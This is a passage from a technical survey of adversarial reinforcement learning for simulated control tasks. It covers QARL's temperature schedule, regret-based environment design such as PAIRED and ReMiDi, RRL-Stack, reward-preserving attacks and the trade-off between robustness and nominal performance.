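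$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;J(\pi,\nu)+\beta H(\pi)-\alpha H(\nu).$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the *temperatures* of the adversary and the agent. The adversary's temperature helps training converge and also controls the difficulty of the task. At the solution, the adversary chooses each action $b$ with probability proportional to $e^{-Q(s,b)/\alpha}$, where $Q(s,b)$ is the value to the agent, including the entropy terms, of what follows when the adversary takes action $b$ in state $s$. If the adversary has two possible pushes, and one lowers this value by 1 point more than the other, it chooses the more harmful push 52 per cent of the time at $\alpha=10$, 73 per cent at $\alpha=1$ and more than 99.99 per cent at $\alpha=0.1$.

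Economists call this kind of imperfect choice *bounded rationality*. When both players respond to each other this way, the result is a *quantal response equilibrium*, which approaches a Nash equilibrium as both temperatures fall to zero. A high-temperature adversary can still push as hard as the limit allows, but it pushes nearly at random, so its pushes often miss the agent's weak points and tend to cancel out.

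QARL lowers the adversary's temperature as the agent improves. Each of its 200 rounds has four steps:

1. Draw several adversary temperatures from a probability distribution $p$.
2. Train the adversary at each temperature, with the agent acting but not learning.
3. Train the agent against the adversary at the same temperatures. Both networks receive the temperature as an input.
4. Update $p$ so that lower temperatures become more likely.

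The last step solves a constrained problem:

$$\min_{p}\;D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{target}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim p}[J(\alpha)]\ge\xi,\quad D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})\le\delta.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The objective moves $p$ towards a target concentrated near zero temperature. The first constraint requires the agent's expected return to stay above a threshold $\xi$, and the second limits how far $p$ can move in one round. QARL again uses importance sampling, this time to estimate the expected return by reweighting runs collected at the old temperatures.

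In the experiments, the average temperature started at 0.05 and had a target of 0.001. The adversary was therefore never completely random, unlike in the idealised description of the method.

### Results on 15 control tasks

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with several methods on 15 simulated control tasks, using ten random seeds for each. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with an entropy term, trained without an adversary. The other methods included CAT, the Langevin method of Kamalaruban and colleagues, and a "force curriculum" that applied QARL's automatic schedule to the adversary's maximum force instead of its temperature. The table gives average changes relative to SAC.

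| Method | "Performance" | "Robustness" |
|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin method | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |

The performance column measures fresh-adversary return, although Reddi and colleagues use the phrase "nominal performance" when discussing the results. Averaging the percentage changes in fresh-adversary return over the 15 tasks reproduces the column's figures to within about 0.2 points for the four methods other than QARL, whereas the returns without an adversary do not fit. For QARL, the same calculation gives about +7.6 per cent instead of +4.2, which does not change the ranking.

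The robustness column measures return under changed masses and friction, with no adversary present. A few tasks with very low returns inflate QARL's average gain. When the task was to make a hopper stand, QARL's agents averaged 12 and SAC's averaged 4, which counts as a 200 per cent gain even though both nearly failed. That task's results are also puzzling, because SAC's agents earned 248 against a fresh adversary but only 8 without one. QARL's median gain across the 15 tasks was about 26 per cent, which is still substantial.

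Gradually strengthening the adversary did not always help, and what the schedule changes seems to matter as much as whether there is one. The force curriculum did worse on both measures than RARL, which used full force from the start. CAT did much worse than RARL against fresh adversaries, though its adversary also differed in that it computed each disturbance by gradient descent instead of learning a policy.

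The timing of the temperature changes also matters. With a linear schedule, the cheetah's average return under changed physics was 233, compared with 260 for the automatic schedule. The return also depended on the threshold $\xi$, at about 266 for thresholds of 20 and 30 and about 233 for 5 and 100. If the threshold is too low, the adversary improves before the agent is ready, and if it is too high, the adversary never gets past the early stages.

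Reddi and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to walk through a maze while the adversary blew wind across part of it. RARL settled on a poor policy. QARL's robot reached the goal by anchoring one leg to the ground and moving with the others. It could withstand wind four times as strong as in training. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied the same idea to moving obstacles and tested it in unfamiliar mazes and on a simulated four-legged robot.

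### The sparse-reward cartpole

The clearest evidence that an adversary can block exploration comes from two versions of one task in the QARL experiments. In both, the agent moves a cart to swing a hanging pole upright while the adversary pushes on the pole, with the same force limit. One version gives partial reward as the pole rises, while the *sparse* version gives reward only when the pole is nearly upright.

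| Method | Partial reward: fresh adversary | Partial reward: no adversary | Sparse reward: fresh adversary | Sparse reward: no adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 365 | 368 | 188 | 186 |
| RARL | 364 | 366 | 47 | 49 |
| QARL | 367 | 365 | 203 | 255 |

With partial reward, the three methods perform almost identically. With sparse reward, RARL's return falls to about a quarter of SAC's, even in tests without an adversary, so most RARL agents had probably failed to learn the task at all. Reddi and colleagues explain that an adversary can easily hinder an agent that rarely sees reward, as the ten-step example also suggests.

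This one task accounts for most of RARL's shortfall in the performance column. RARL's average over the other 14 tasks is only about 0.6 per cent below SAC's. Full-strength adversaries therefore hindered learning much less when rewards were frequent, although RARL also fell well behind on the standing hopper and a running four-legged robot.

QARL's agents even outperformed SAC's on the sparse task when tested without an adversary. The adversary's nearly random pushes early in training may have helped them discover the upright position, but ten seeds are too few to be sure, because agents tend to either solve this task or fail it completely.

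The schedule still had to be gradual. Reddi and colleagues tried five values of $\delta$, which limits how far the temperature distribution can move per round. On the sparse cartpole with changed masses, average returns were 158, 142 and 184 for values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, but zero for 0.7 and 1.0. They attribute such failures to the adversary changing too abruptly for the agent to adapt.

On this task, the two force schedules, CAT and the force curriculum, averaged 3 and 1 in the unmodified simulator, which looks like complete failure, but about 110 each when the masses varied around their normal values. These results conflict, so it is unclear whether gradually raising the force solved the exploration problem.

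Reddi et al., Andam et al., and Schott, Gherbi et al. all judge their agents by return, which is only indirect evidence about exploration. A RARL agent with a low return might never have raised the pole, or might have raised it often but failed to keep it there. A more direct test of how adversary strength affects exploration would record how many distinct states an agent visits and the share of training runs in which it earns any reward.

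## Adversaries that must leave the task solvable

An adversary rewarded with the negative of the agent's return does best by making the task impossible, if its limits allow that. Gradually increasing the adversary's strength only delays this outcome if the final strength is enough to prevent any success. Another remedy is to change the adversary's reward so that making the task impossible is no longer rewarded.

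Suppose an adversary can set one of three tasks:

| Task | Best achievable return | Agent's current return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard but solvable | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's return picks the impossible task, from which the agent learns nothing. If the adversary instead maximises *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's, it picks the hard task, because regret on the impossible task is zero. Once the agent's return on the hard task reaches 7.5, regret there is only 0.5, so the adversary switches to the easy task, where regret is still 1.

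The change of objective also affects which policy counts as robust. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares a policy that earns 0 in both of two environments with one that earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The first policy has the better worst-case return, but its worst-case regret is 100, compared with 1 for the second policy.

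They also proved that minimising the worst-case regret gives a policy that succeeds on every solvable task, under two conditions. A single policy must be able to succeed on all of these tasks, and the gap between the lowest return for a success and the highest return for a failure must be wider than the spread of returns within either group. On any task, the best possible policy can beat this one only by getting a higher return for the same outcome, so this policy's regret is always smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails a solvable task has regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't minimise the worst-case regret.

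### PAIRED

Calculating regret requires the best achievable return, which is rarely known. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second agent, the *antagonist*, in a method called Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. Each round works as follows:

1. The adversary builds a task, such as a maze.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
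3. The algorithm subtracts the agent's average return from the antagonist's best return to estimate regret.
4. The adversary and antagonist update to raise this number, and the agent updates to lower it.

In an impossible maze, the agent and the antagonist both score 0, so the adversary gets no reward. The method also favours easier tasks among those the agent fails. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, reaching the goal earns 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit used. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that needs 25 steps earns 0.91, and one that needs 125 earns 0.55. If the agent fails both mazes, the adversary gains more from the one the antagonist solves in 25 steps, and it needs to build harder mazes only once the agent has learned the easy ones.

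If the three learners reach a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response, the agent minimises its worst-case regret. Without that coordination, an equilibrium guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as the antagonist in every task, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

In the maze experiments, the adversary placed the start, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid of 169 squares. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents solved 40 per cent of trials in a labyrinth and 18 per cent in a harder maze. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved 10 per cent of trials in the labyrinth and none in the harder maze, and agents trained on random mazes solved none in either. Each figure comes from five seeds, with ten trials per seed.

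A second experiment used the simulated hopper, with an adversary that twisted its joints. Over 300 training iterations, the adversary's strength rose from a tenth of the agent's to equal it. At full strength, the return-minimising adversary drove the agent's reward to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary, under the same limit, left the task solvable, and agents trained against it coped better with changed physics.

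Training an adversary on regret still requires some solvable tasks at the start. When Dennis and colleagues let the adversary fill in the maze square by square, with no cap on the number of walls, the paths that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps instead of 15. They suspect that the untrained adversary built mostly impossible mazes. Both agents would then have scored 0, leaving the adversary no signal to learn from.

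### A third learner to balance

PAIRED adds a learner to a system already hard to keep stable. The adversary's reward depends on two policies that keep changing, and it arrives only after the adversary has finished designing a task. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the adversary often settled early on a narrow range of designs.

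They also found that the agent can fall permanently behind. In a car-racing task, the adversary built tracks that the antagonist could drive and the agent couldn't. After about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler, yet the agent still failed on them. Regret stayed high, so the adversary had no incentive to build anything else. After 5 million steps, the agent could not drive a simple round track that the antagonist drove easily, although both used the same algorithm and trained on the same tracks.

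The antagonist can get stuck too, which would limit how hard the tasks become. Dennis and colleagues tried giving the antagonist role to whichever player was currently better, and also a larger population of players. Both versions did worse than a fixed antagonist, perhaps because the adversary could no longer coordinate with the antagonist.

Mediratta and colleagues added an entropy bonus and had the agent partly imitate the antagonist. The table shows the share of 12 test mazes that agents solved after training on mazes with 25 walls, averaged over five seeds.

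| Training method | Solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust prioritised level replay | 64% |

Imitation helped only when combined with the entropy bonus. On car racing, the best version had the two players imitate each other, and it beat the replay method. On mazes with up to 60 walls, the entropy bonus worked best alone. A designer therefore has to tune these remedies for each task.

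The replay method in the last row generates random tasks, estimates the agent's regret on each, stores those with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. It trains no adversary or antagonist, so only one learner has to be kept stable, but it depends even more on a good estimate of regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) combines replay with PAIRED and proves that the combination still minimises worst-case regret at equilibrium.

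### Biased estimates of regret

PAIRED underestimates regret when the antagonist is poor, and it can overestimate regret when it takes the best of several attempts by the antagonist. Suppose a task is a coin toss that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. No policy can influence the toss, so the true regret is 0. But an antagonist with four attempts wins at least once 94 per cent of the time, so its best reward averages about 0.94. The agent averages 0.5, which makes the estimated regret about 0.44.

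Replay methods mostly use one of two estimates. One subtracts the return the agent expects from the highest return it has achieved on the task. The other averages the amounts by which the agent did better than it expected, ignoring the times when it did worse. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both on 2,500 layouts of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from layouts the robot never solved to those it always solved. The first estimate correlated slightly with the success rate but did not identify the layouts that the robot solved only sometimes. The second identified those layouts weakly, and also gave high scores to layouts the robot had already mastered. They attribute these results to the agent's poor predictions of its own return, since the robot sees little of its surroundings.

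They found that exact regret works well in problems small enough for it to be computed, which suggests that the problem lies in the estimates, not the objective. Their replacement scores a task by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score peaks when the agent succeeds half the time and is zero for mastered and impossible tasks. Training on high-scoring tasks beat the replay methods in four environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score, and *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that regret estimates are noisy when rewards are sparse.

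The success-rate score does not distinguish impossible tasks from solvable ones that the agent has never solved. If the agent has a 5 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail all of its first ten attempts about 60 per cent of the time, and the task will score zero. More attempts reduce this error but require more simulation.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) returns to estimating regret, using moments in a run when the agent could expect a higher return than it eventually got. For example, suppose an agent expects a return of 0.3 at the start and then reaches a position from which it could expect 0.7. In a deterministic environment, some policy could repeat those moves and earn 0.7, so the agent's regret is at least 0.4 (ignoring discounting). This method can identify hard tasks even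 when no run has fully succeeded.

The reasoning fails if the agent overestimates its prospects, because an impossible task can then score highly. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any task the agent has never solved, which brings back part of the blind spot. They also have the adversary build each maze while the agent explores it, so that the adversary receives feedback on individual choices. Their estimate improved every method they combined it with. Building mazes during exploration helped most in large mazes, where random generation rarely produces the hardest cases, such as a locked door that blocks the only path and forces the agent to find a key.

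Even exact regret can pick tasks that are too hard to learn from yet. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, instead score a task by how much a trial update on it changes the agent's parameters. For one small gradient step of size $h$, the expected improvement is approximately

$$\nabla J\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}})=\frac{1}{h}\lVert\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

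On unfamiliar mazes, their agents averaged 0.96 over the middle half of results, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method. The formula assumes an exact gradient. With a noisy gradient, the squared change also includes the variance of the noise, so a task with random rewards can get a high score even if the agent can learn nothing from it.

### When regret cannot fall any further

An adversary with perfect estimates of regret can still stop the agent from learning. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 for finding the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. It can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average, but in each maze a policy suited to that maze would earn 1. Regret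 is therefore 1 in each maze, and training can't reduce it in both. The agent can earn at most 0.9 in ordinary mazes, so its regret there is at most 0.9, and the adversary stops setting them even if the agent hasn't learned to solve them.

Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. In one of their tests, the agent must pick the one correct lever out of 64, and the adversary decides whether to show it the answer. The reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other, or 10 and −10 if the answer is hidden. An agent that guesses has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, whereas regret is at most 2 when it is shown. For agents trained with exact regret, the answer was almost always hidden during training, and they failed to use it when it was shown.

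Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains until the adversary settles on a set of tasks, then excludes those tasks and any that look the same to the agent. It repeats this on the remaining tasks while preserving the agent's behaviour in situations that the excluded tasks could produce. In theory, worst-case regret on the remaining tasks never rises from one stage to the next, and the overall worst case stays at its minimum. ReMiDi agents always pulled the correct lever when they could see the answer. In a test with simulated robots where the adversary could replace walking with a guessing game, a two-legged walker earned an average of 344 with ReMiDi and 126 with ordinary regret training over ten seeds.

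To use ReMiDi, a designer has to know which situations each task can produce. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this in their experiments, but it often can't be calculated. They built those experiments to cause stagnation, which they say has rarely been a serious problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate for the adversary to reliably find tasks that cause it. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

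### RRL-Stack: weighing harm against solvability

Huang and colleagues make the balance between difficulty and solvability adjustable. In their method, RRL-Stack, the adversary with parameters $\omega$ maximises

$$-\alpha J(\theta,\omega)+(1-\alpha)V^*(\omega),$$

where $J$ is the agent's return and $V^*$ is the best achievable return in the adversary's environment. An *oracle* agent, which trains in that environment each round until it stops improving, estimates $V^*$. At $\alpha=1$ the game is zero-sum. At $\alpha=0.5$ the adversary maximises half the regret, and at $\alpha=0$ it simply makes the task as rewarding as possible for the oracle.

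In the three-task example, the adversary picks the easy task when $\alpha$ is below 0.22, the hard one between 0.22 and 0.8, and the impossible one above 0.8. These thresholds move as the agent learns. At $\alpha=0.6$, the adversary's reward for the hard task starts at $0.4\times8-0.6\times2=2$ but becomes negative once the agent's return passes 5.3. The reward for the impossible task is always zero, so the adversary can switch to it before the agent has mastered the hard one. This can't happen at $\alpha=0.5$, where the reward is proportional to regret, which is never negative. Below 0.5, the adversary gets a positive reward even for a fully mastered task, so it favours tasks with high returns.

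The agent updates with the Stackelberg gradient described earlier. The gradient's correction for the adversary's response generally remains even when the adversary has fully adapted, unlike in a zero-sum game, because the adversary's objective also includes the oracle's return.

In one experiment, the agent drives a car on a highway ramp and has to join the main road, while the adversary controls how aggressively another car accelerates. A zero-sum adversary, updated three times per agent update, soon learned to block the lane before the agent could enter it. From about the 20th iteration, the agent's reward stayed at its lowest level, even in tests without the adversary, and the agent learned only to drive into the end of the ramp. With RRL-Stack at $\alpha=0.5$, the agent learned to enter the middle lane and immediately move on to the far one, out of the other car's way. It also did much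 better in tests across the full range of aggressiveness. The two methods differ in both the adversary's reward and the agent's update rule, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed, although the blocked lane is clearly a result of the reward.

The second experiment is a simulated lunar lander whose commands take effect late. During training, the adversary chose a delay of 0 to 10 steps at every moment, but in testing the delay was constant. RRL-Stack did better than the other methods, mainly at delays of up to 3 steps. Every method did badly at delays above 4 steps.

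Huang and colleagues used the lander to compare values of $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not robust to delays |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | Robust |
| 0.6 and 1 | Too cautious |
| Adjusted automatically | About as good as 0.4 and 0.5 |

The poor result at 0.6 fits the calculation above, in which an adversary with $\alpha$ over 0.5 returns to impossible tasks too early. The automatic version chooses the $\alpha$ that minimizes the length of the combined gradient of the adversary's two aims, which gives less weight to the aim with the larger gradient. For example, if the gradient for harming the agent is three times as long as the oracle's and at right angles to it, $\alpha$ is 0.1.

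A further test on the lander kept the objective fixed at $\alpha=0.5$ and varied only the update rule. It compared the Stackelberg gradient with ordinary alternating updates that had either one or three adversary updates per agent update. Training with the Stackelberg gradient was steadier, and the results varied less between seeds. This test is better evidence for the update rule than the highway test is.

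All of these results come from five random seeds, with 48 test episodes for each, which is too few seeds to estimate variability precisely. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Five seeds are enough to notice that an adversary has blocked the road, but not to establish that 0.5 is a better setting than 0.6 in general.

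### Reward-preserving attacks

PAIRED and RRL-Stack score whole tasks, but a disturbance that is harmless at one point in a run can be ruinous at another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains. Strong attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to avoid it if there is another route, but they have to stay weak if the bridge is the only way across.

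Their *reward-preserving attacks* set a limit for every state $s$ and action $a$. An attack $\xi$ is allowed only if

$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a)\ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^*_{\text{nominal}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

Each $Q^*$ is the best return achievable from that point by a policy adapted to the attack in question, to the worst permitted attack or to the absence of an attack. If the best return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, $\alpha=0.6$ requires that at least 68 remain achievable. Setting $\alpha=1$ permits only attacks that don't reduce the best achievable return, and $\alpha=0$ permits any attack. RRL-Stack uses $\alpha$ for an unrelated parameter with the opposite effect, where $\alpha=1$ makes the adversary purely hostile.

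The limit also affects which risks the agent learns to avoid. Suppose the bridge has the values just given, and a detour is worth 90 without an attack and 50 under the worst one. If attacks are as strong as the limit allows, the bridge is worth 68 at $\alpha=0.6$ and the detour 74, so the agent should take the detour. At $\alpha=0.9$, the bridge is worth 92 and the detour 86, so the agent should cross the bridge. If the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, the limit shrinks every value by the same factor and their order doesn't change. The agent then learns to recover from disturbances but has no incentive to choose safer routes.

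In a small grid world, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues could calculate these policies approximately. A standard worst-case method produced a policy so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while the reward-preserving version with $\alpha=0.3$ produced one that reached the goal.

With neural networks, the best achievable returns are unknown, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the ideal policy. A critic network learns to predict that copy's return after a perturbation of a given size. At each step, the attacker checks 40 sizes and finds the largest that the critic predicts will preserve enough return. It then draws the actual size at random, with a 1 per cent chance of exceeding this limit. The random draw gives the critic varied data, but it makes most attacks mild, and the average size before capping is less than a quarter of the limit. An existing gradient-based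 attack sets the direction of the perturbation.

This method did better overall than constant or random strengths in the cheetah comparison described earlier. The cheetah trained for 20 million steps without attacks and then for another 30 million with them. Agents trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 did well at all test strengths, and $\alpha=0.6$ was best. Across three kinds of attack, agents trained for one particular strength were sometimes slightly better at that strength.

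The advantage of 0.6 over nearby values is uncertain because it was tested with only three seeds and one robot. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues left attacks on the dynamics for later work, so they have not tested the deep learning version on a problem like the bridge, where a disturbance can physically end the run.

Using a copy of the agent also weakens the guarantee early in training. If the copy gets no reward with or without an attack, the gap between its two returns is zero, and even the strongest attack satisfies the limit. The method can protect what an agent has already learned, but it may not keep a task learnable for an untrained agent. The cheetah's long training without attacks avoided this problem.

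## Performance when no adversary is present

Training against an adversary can make an agent worse at the task when the adversary is absent, even if the adversary leaves the task solvable. A walking robot that has learned to expect a shove may take short, careful steps and so walk more slowly when nothing pushes it. The best policy under attack then differs from the best policy without an attack, and longer training against the adversary won't recover the lost speed.

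Agents also lose nominal return for reasons that better training could fix. The network may be too small, or the data too scarce, for the agent to learn good behaviour both with and without an adversary. Training can also fail because the agent cycles, forgets a skill or never finds the reward. RARL failed in this way on the sparse cartpole. Its agents did equally badly with and without an adversary, so they had not traded nominal return for robustness. If another policy does better both with and without the adversary, at least part of an agent's loss is avoidable.

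The worst-case objective itself causes some avoidable loss. Suppose two policies both earn 5 against the worst adversary, but one earns 10 with no adversary and the other earns 7. Training on worst-case return alone does not favor the first. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a policy with the best worst-case return need not be Pareto optimal, so another policy may do at least as well in every environment and better in some. At least one of the worst-case-optimal policies is Pareto optimal, though, and including some runs without an adversary gives the agent an incentive to find it.

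### The price in linear control

In the one-dimensional control problem described earlier, the price of robustness can be calculated exactly. If random noise with variance 1 disturbs the state at every step, the average cost per step with no adversary is

$$N(K)=\frac{1+K^2}{1-(2.7+0.45K)^2}.$$

The table compares this nominal cost with the worst-case gain for several controllers. Lower is better in both columns.

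| $K$ | Nominal cost | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| −4.60 | 36.7 | 1.33 |
| −5.20 (best without an adversary) | 32.2 | 0.86 |
| −5.50 (equilibrium with the adversary) | 32.9 | 0.75 |
| −6.00 (lowest gain) | 37.0 | 0.63 |
| −6.60 | 48.1 | 0.95 |

Moving from the ordinary controller to the equilibrium raises the nominal cost by about 2 per cent and cuts the gain from 0.86 to 0.75. Going on to −6 raises the cost by another 12 per cent and cuts the gain by a similar amount. Cost and gain trade off only between −5.20 and −6. The equilibrium controller has both a lower nominal cost and a lower gain than a run that stopped at −6.60, although that run might look as if it had accepted a much higher cost in exchange for robustness.

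The trade-off exists here because the objective penalizes control effort. Without that penalty ($R_u=0$), the controller $K=-6$ would cancel the state completely at every step and have both the lowest nominal cost and the lowest gain.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, studied the price in linear systems of any size. They start from an exact formula for the extra nominal cost of a controller. For the one-dimensional example, it is

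$$N(K)-N(K^*)=\frac{\big(1+0.45^2\,N(K^*)\big)(K-K^*)^2}{1-(2.7+0.45K)^2},$$

where $K^*$ is the best controller without an adversary. For the equilibrium controller this gives 0.7. Moving twice as far from $K^*$, to −5.80, costs 2.7, or about four times as much, so a little robustness is cheap and more of it quickly becomes expensive.

Their disturbance has a random part and an adversarial part. The adversary pays a penalty of $c^2$ times the square of its disturbance, so a larger $c$ means a weaker adversary. When $c$ is large enough, the extra nominal cost lies between two bounds that scale as

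$$\frac{\sigma^2\eta^2}{c^4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu c^4},$$

with further factors that depend on the system. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\nu$ measures how easily the agent can control the system, and $\eta$ measures how strongly disturbances build up under the ordinary controller. Doubling $c$ divides both bounds by about 16, because the change in the controller shrinks as $1/c^2$ and the cost depends on its square.

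The quantity $\nu$ measures how much the agent can move the state in the direction that is hardest to control. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the agent controls an object's speed directly, and each step adds $\rho$ times the speed to its position. When $\rho$ is small, the agent can barely affect the position. Over two control steps, $\nu$ is 0.04 at $\rho=0.3$ and 0.49 at $\rho=1.2$. In simulations, the gap in nominal cost between the ordinary and robust controllers shrank steadily as $\rho$ rose over this range, as the upper bound suggests.

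The lower bound depends on how long disturbances persist. If the state shrinks to 0.36 of its previous value at each step, as it does under the ordinary controller in the one-dimensional example, the squared effects of a unit disturbance add up to 1.15. If it shrinks only to 0.9, they add up to 5.3. Other things being equal, robustness reduces performance without an adversary more in the second system.

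Lee and colleagues also simulated a simplified model of Boeing 747 flight. Under purely random noise, the ordinary controller did best and the adversarially robust one did almost as well. When the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the robust controller did best, even though no adversary was present. An ordinary controller is optimal only for the noise its designer assumed, so a robust one can do better in everyday use if that assumption is slightly wrong.

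These bounds compare the best possible controllers for the two objectives. They do not cover performance losses from a small network or failed training, and these losses can be much larger in deep reinforcement learning.

### RARL's higher returns without an adversary

Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that adversarial training could raise nominal return. They trained 50 agents per task, each from a different random seed, and compared RARL with TRPO alone. The table shows the best agent from each method, tested with no adversary.

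| Task | TRPO alone | RARL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 | +7% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1% |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 | −1% |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 | +8% |

If returns follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 agents lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so a table comparing the best agents favours the method with more variable results. That probably doesn't explain RARL's lead, because its returns varied less between seeds and its average was also higher on all four tasks apart from the pendulum.

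Training with an adversary can't raise the highest return possible in the undisturbed environment, so the gains on the cheetah and walker mean that TRPO alone had stopped short of the best policy. Pinto and colleagues compare the adversary to hard-example mining, in which a learner concentrates on the cases it gets wrong. This could help even in an undisturbed environment, since a walking robot sometimes stumbles without being pushed and needs to recover. The pushes may also have moved agents away from poor gaits they would otherwise have settled on. Or the RARL agents may simply have trained more, since both methods ran for 500 rounds but a round of RARL can contain several agent updates.

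Later studies with stronger base algorithms found less benefit. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021) added two small adversaries to SAC that shifted the states it used to estimate future reward. They tested ten seeds per task. On the hopper, walker and ant, the agents coped with a wider range of masses and friction, with little or no loss of performance in the unmodified environment. On the cheetah and humanoid, adversarial training slowed learning and did not improve robustness.

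The cheetah was one of the two tasks where RARL raised nominal return. Plain SAC can earn about 11,000 on a cheetah task of this kind, roughly twice what TRPO earned in Pinto and colleagues' experiments, so an adversary has fewer shortcomings in training to make up for.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) trained RARL on top of SAC with five seeds. It reports RARL's return against a fresh adversary but SAC's return with no adversary, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, RARL came within 3 per cent of SAC on the walker, cheetah and cartpole. A competent adversary should lower the return, which suggests that RARL training only slightly reduced performance without an adversary on these tasks, unless the fresh adversaries were weak.

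### ATLA and the value of memory

Training against false observations caused larger losses in nominal return. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, introduced ATLA, the alternating method that earlier sections used as a baseline. ATLA makes one agent update and one adversary update per round, both with PPO. They tested it with ordinary networks, which see only the current observation, and with LSTMs, which also retain information from earlier ones. The table gives the nominal return, with the return under the strongest of hundreds of attacks in brackets.

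| Task | PPO | ATLA | PPO with memory | ATLA with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 (636) | 2,559 (976) | 3,060 (784) | 3,487 (1,224) |
| Walker | 4,472 (1,086) | 3,138 (2,213) | 2,785 (1,259) | 3,920 (3,219) |
| Ant | 5,687 (−872) | 4,894 (33) | 5,696 (−513) | 5,612 (716) |
| Cheetah | 7,117 (−660) | 5,417 (2,170) | 5,609 (−886) | 5,766 (2,485) |

ATLA lowered nominal return by 14 to 30 per cent without memory. With memory, it lowered nominal return by 1 per cent on the ant task and raised it on the other three tasks.

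Memory can help an agent that receives false observations, because earlier observations and actions contain clues to its true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show this in a small grid world where the adversary can make the agent believe it is in a neighbouring square. The ordinary optimal policy repeatedly walked into a trap, while a policy with only eight memory states earned almost the full reward under the same attack. A memoryless agent may therefore have to accept a compromise that an agent with memory can avoid.

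But the returns in the table overstate the benefit. On the hopper, walker and cheetah, ATLA trained for 5 million steps and plain PPO for 2 million. PPO with memory also did badly on the walker, which makes ATLA's 41 per cent gain there look better than it is. The ant gives the fairest comparison, because every method trained on it for 10 million steps. There, adding memory cut the nominal loss from 14 per cent to 1 per cent.

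SA-Reg penalizes an agent for acting differently when the observation is false. Adding it to ATLA with memory raised the cheetah's nominal return from 5,766 to 6,157 and its return under attack from 2,485 to 4,806. Too large a penalty can lower both returns. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues used SA-Reg alone on the hopper and raised its weight to 1, nominal return fell to 1,436 and the agent was still less robust than their ATLA agents.

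Each return in the table comes from a single agent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 21 agents per method, ranked them by their lowest return under four kinds of attack, and reported the median agent. They then attacked that agent with newly trained adversaries. Choosing the median agent avoids reporting a lucky run, but an agent with median robustness may not have a typical nominal return. The standard deviations measure variation between 50 episodes of the chosen agent, so they don't show how much nominal return differs between training runs.

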